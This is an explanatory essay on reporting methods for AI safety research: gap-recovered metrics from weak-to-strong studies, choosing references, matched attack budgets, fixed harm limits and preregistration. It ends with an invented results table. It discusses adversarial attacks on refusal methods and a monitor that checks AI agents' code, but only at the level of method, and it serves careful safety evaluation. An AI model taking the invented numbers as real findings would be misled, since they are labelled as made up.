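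Averaging shares over several tasks can hide the problem. Suppose a method goes from 0.50 to 0.70 on a task with a ceiling of 0.90, and from 0.50 to 0.48 on a task with a ceiling of 0.51. The shares are 50% and −200%, and their average is −75%. Dividing the total gain by the total gap gives 44%, which describes the overall result much better.

Researchers can also exclude tasks with too little room, provided they set the rule without looking at the method's results. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the weak-to-strong experiments on open models, left out four of its 25 datasets because the floor, the student and the ceiling all scored above 0.999. Its post acknowledges that one graph also cuts off some extremely low shares. Chen and colleagues accepted a benchmark only if the untouched model scored between 0.05 and 0.9 and it had at least 25 gradable samples. These limits are lenient,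 since at a score near 0.9 with 200 questions, the usual 95% margin of error is about four points, or about 40% of the remaining gap to a perfect score.

### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues, whose weak-to-strong study made the recovered share familiar in AI safety, chose their ceiling more carefully than many who later used the formula. They wanted it to represent "everything the strong model knows" about a task, so they fine-tuned the same strong model on true labels and scored it on the same test as the student. For the language tasks, they split each training set in half, trained the weak model on one half with true labels, and had it label the other half for the student.

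"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" acknowledges that its methods were checked against the true labels many times during development, which nobody could do when supervising a model that knows more than people do. To limit the effect of these checks on its results, the study held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks during development. On the language tasks, using true labels just to decide when to stop training raised the share of the performance gap recovered by about 10 percentage points over stopping by the weak labels.

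They also worried that the strong models had already seen similar tasks answered by people in their main training data, which would make the knowledge unusually easy to bring out. If a future model has abilities that no human text demonstrates, a method that recovers 80% of the gap today might recover much less.

Burns and colleagues also tested adding the weak model's verdict to every question, so that the student could copy it. The average share fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with their confidence term. The share therefore depends on the pair of models and the kind of errors the weak model makes as much as on the training method.

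The share can also rank results differently than the scores do. In an image experiment, Burns and colleagues used an old classifier with 56.6% accuracy to supervise two stronger models.

| Strong model | Ceiling | Student's accuracy | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 63.7% | 60.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 74.9% | 64.2% | 41.5% |

The second student is more accurate but recovers a smaller share because its ceiling is much higher. Someone who needs an image classifier should choose the second student, while someone studying how much knowledge weak labels leave unused should compare the shares recovered.

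Using the weak supervisor's performance as the floor is also open to question. In chess, some strong models trained by much weaker ones did worse than the same strong model with no fine-tuning. Such a model can still recover a positive share of the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling, so a developer would want the performance of the strong model without fine-tuning as a second floor.

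Later work found other limits. EleutherAI found that students beat their supervisors on all 21 usable datasets, but saw only weak evidence that the confidence term helped at its smaller model sizes. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves, for an idealised task, that a strong model starting from random weights fails to learn even from true labels and scores below the weak supervisor, which puts the ceiling below the floor. With a floor of 0.60 and a ceiling of 0.50, a student that scored 0.65 would recover −50% of the gap despite beating both. Chen and colleagues replaced the trained ceiling with a perfect score.

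### Several references under the same stress tests

A developer, a researcher and a safety team need different references, so a paper that reports only one will mislead some of its readers. Reporting several takes little extra work once the scores exist. Comparing a method with several references is also more informative. For example, if a method beats the prompt but falls far short of the oracle, it is useful now and a better one can probably be found.

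The references should go through every stress test the method does, such as new topics, other languages, hostile users or further training. Otherwise readers can't tell a weakness of the method from the difficulty of the test.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* shows how much the choice of reference can matter. Its best method, ANCHOR, trains reward models on weak labels from one kind of data, and the researchers then tested them on another kind. The ANCHOR models scored 5.45 points below a model trained on true labels for the new kind of data, but only 0.23 points of that gap came from the weak labels. A model trained on true labels for the original kind was also behind, by 5.22 points. Without that second comparison, the whole gap would look like a failure of weak supervision. For a simpler weak-to-strong method, the weak labels accounted for 1.15 points of a 6.37-point gap.

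When users are hostile, the reference and the method should also each face attacks designed for them, with the same number of attempts per request. The best-of-n calculation applies to attackers too, so a reference that faced five attempts per request will look safer than a method that faced fifty. In a relearning test, the reference should get the same extra training and the same choice of learning rates as the method.

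### A fixed limit for safety

When no available method is good enough, beating the best one proves little, so a developer should set a limit on harm from the intended use. If a service's owners expect 10,000 harmful requests a month and will accept at most ten harmful answers, the model may comply with no more than 0.1% of those requests. That limit is a judgement about consequences, so it shouldn't depend on how well current methods perform.

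The limit also determines how large the test has to be. If a model gives no harmful answers in n independent trials, the data rule out failure rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. A perfect result on 100 requests is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 3%, and showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests with no failures. These bounds apply only to requests like those in the test.

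A method should pass only if the whole plausible range of its failure rate is below the limit. In their capability check, Chen and colleagues instead rejected a method only if its score was clearly below the original model's. At their sample sizes, a method could lose around 11 points and still pass. On an instruction-following test, all ten winning methods scored lower than the original models, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, and all ten passed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't certify that capability is unchanged.

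Refusals of harmless requests should have a similar limit. If no method meets both limits, the developer has to restrict the use or wait for a better method.

### Cost and flattering choices

Most research groups may lack the computing to do all this, but some of it requires no extra runs. The curves that Dodge and colleagues recommend use runs that researchers have already made. Equal tuning can also use the same total number of runs, with 30 for each method instead of 55 for the new one and 5 for its rival. It also makes sense to start with the reference that takes the least computing. If a steering method loses to a carefully written prompt, a developer doesn't need a more computationally demanding ceiling to decide against it.

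Full retraining is infeasible for most large models, but Yoon and colleagues also accept a substitute that takes less compute. A paper with neither reference can still report what it tested, for instance that a model no longer reveals something. A small retraining study can't establish what would happen in a large model, but it is better evidence than a large study with no suitable reference.

A more serious objection to reporting several references is that researchers can emphasize whichever one makes their method look best. If a method loses to fine-tuning but beats a prompt, they are likely to mention only the prompt in the abstract. Reporting only one reference doesn't solve this, because they can still choose it after seeing the scores.

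It helps to name the main reference, the tuning budget and the stress tests in advance. Chen and colleagues similarly required their AI agents to write up each method before training. The system froze that text and later published it with the result, and a monitor checked that the code matched it. Such a write-up could also name the reference. Researchers could let someone who prefers the rival method tune it, and they should always publish the raw scores so that readers can calculate other shares. These steps don't prevent a group from choosing an easy test.

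### An example of a results table

The numbers in the table below are invented. A team has a new steering method for making a model refuse harmful requests, and it named LoRA as the main reference before testing the method. The team gave the prompt, LoRA and steering the same 500 labelled examples and tried 40 settings for each. The oracle is a LoRA trained on 25,000 examples. The final test has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests not used in tuning. The team also tested each model against 20 attacks designed for it, and the attack column gives the result under the most successful attack. Margins are 95% ranges, and the last column shows steering's recovered share under attack with each row as the ceiling.

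| Model | Settings tried | Harmful answered, no attack | Harmful answered, strongest attack | Harmless refused | Steering's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched (floor) | – | 30% ± 2.8 | 60% ± 3.0 | 3% ± 1.1 | – |
| Prompt | 40 | 12% ± 2.0 | 45% ± 3.1 | 5% ± 1.4 | 200% (160–267%) |
| LoRA (main reference) | 40 | 6% ± 1.5 | 24% ± 2.6 | 6% ± 1.5 | 83% (74–94%) |
| Steering (new method) | 40 | 9% ± 1.8 | 30% ± 2.8 | 5% ± 1.4 | – |
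| Oracle | 40 | 2% ± 0.9 | 12% ± 2.0 | 4% ± 1.2 | 63% (56–69%) |
| Limit set in advance | – | 1% | 5% | 8% | – |

A developer who can't fine-tune the model should prefer steering to the prompt, since steering withstands attacks better and refuses no more harmless requests. One who can fine-tune should probably use LoRA. The oracle's lead suggests that collecting more examples would help more than switching between steering and LoRA. All the models meet the limit on refusing harmless requests. But under attack, even the oracle answers more than twice as many harmful requests as allowed, so none is safe enough for this use.
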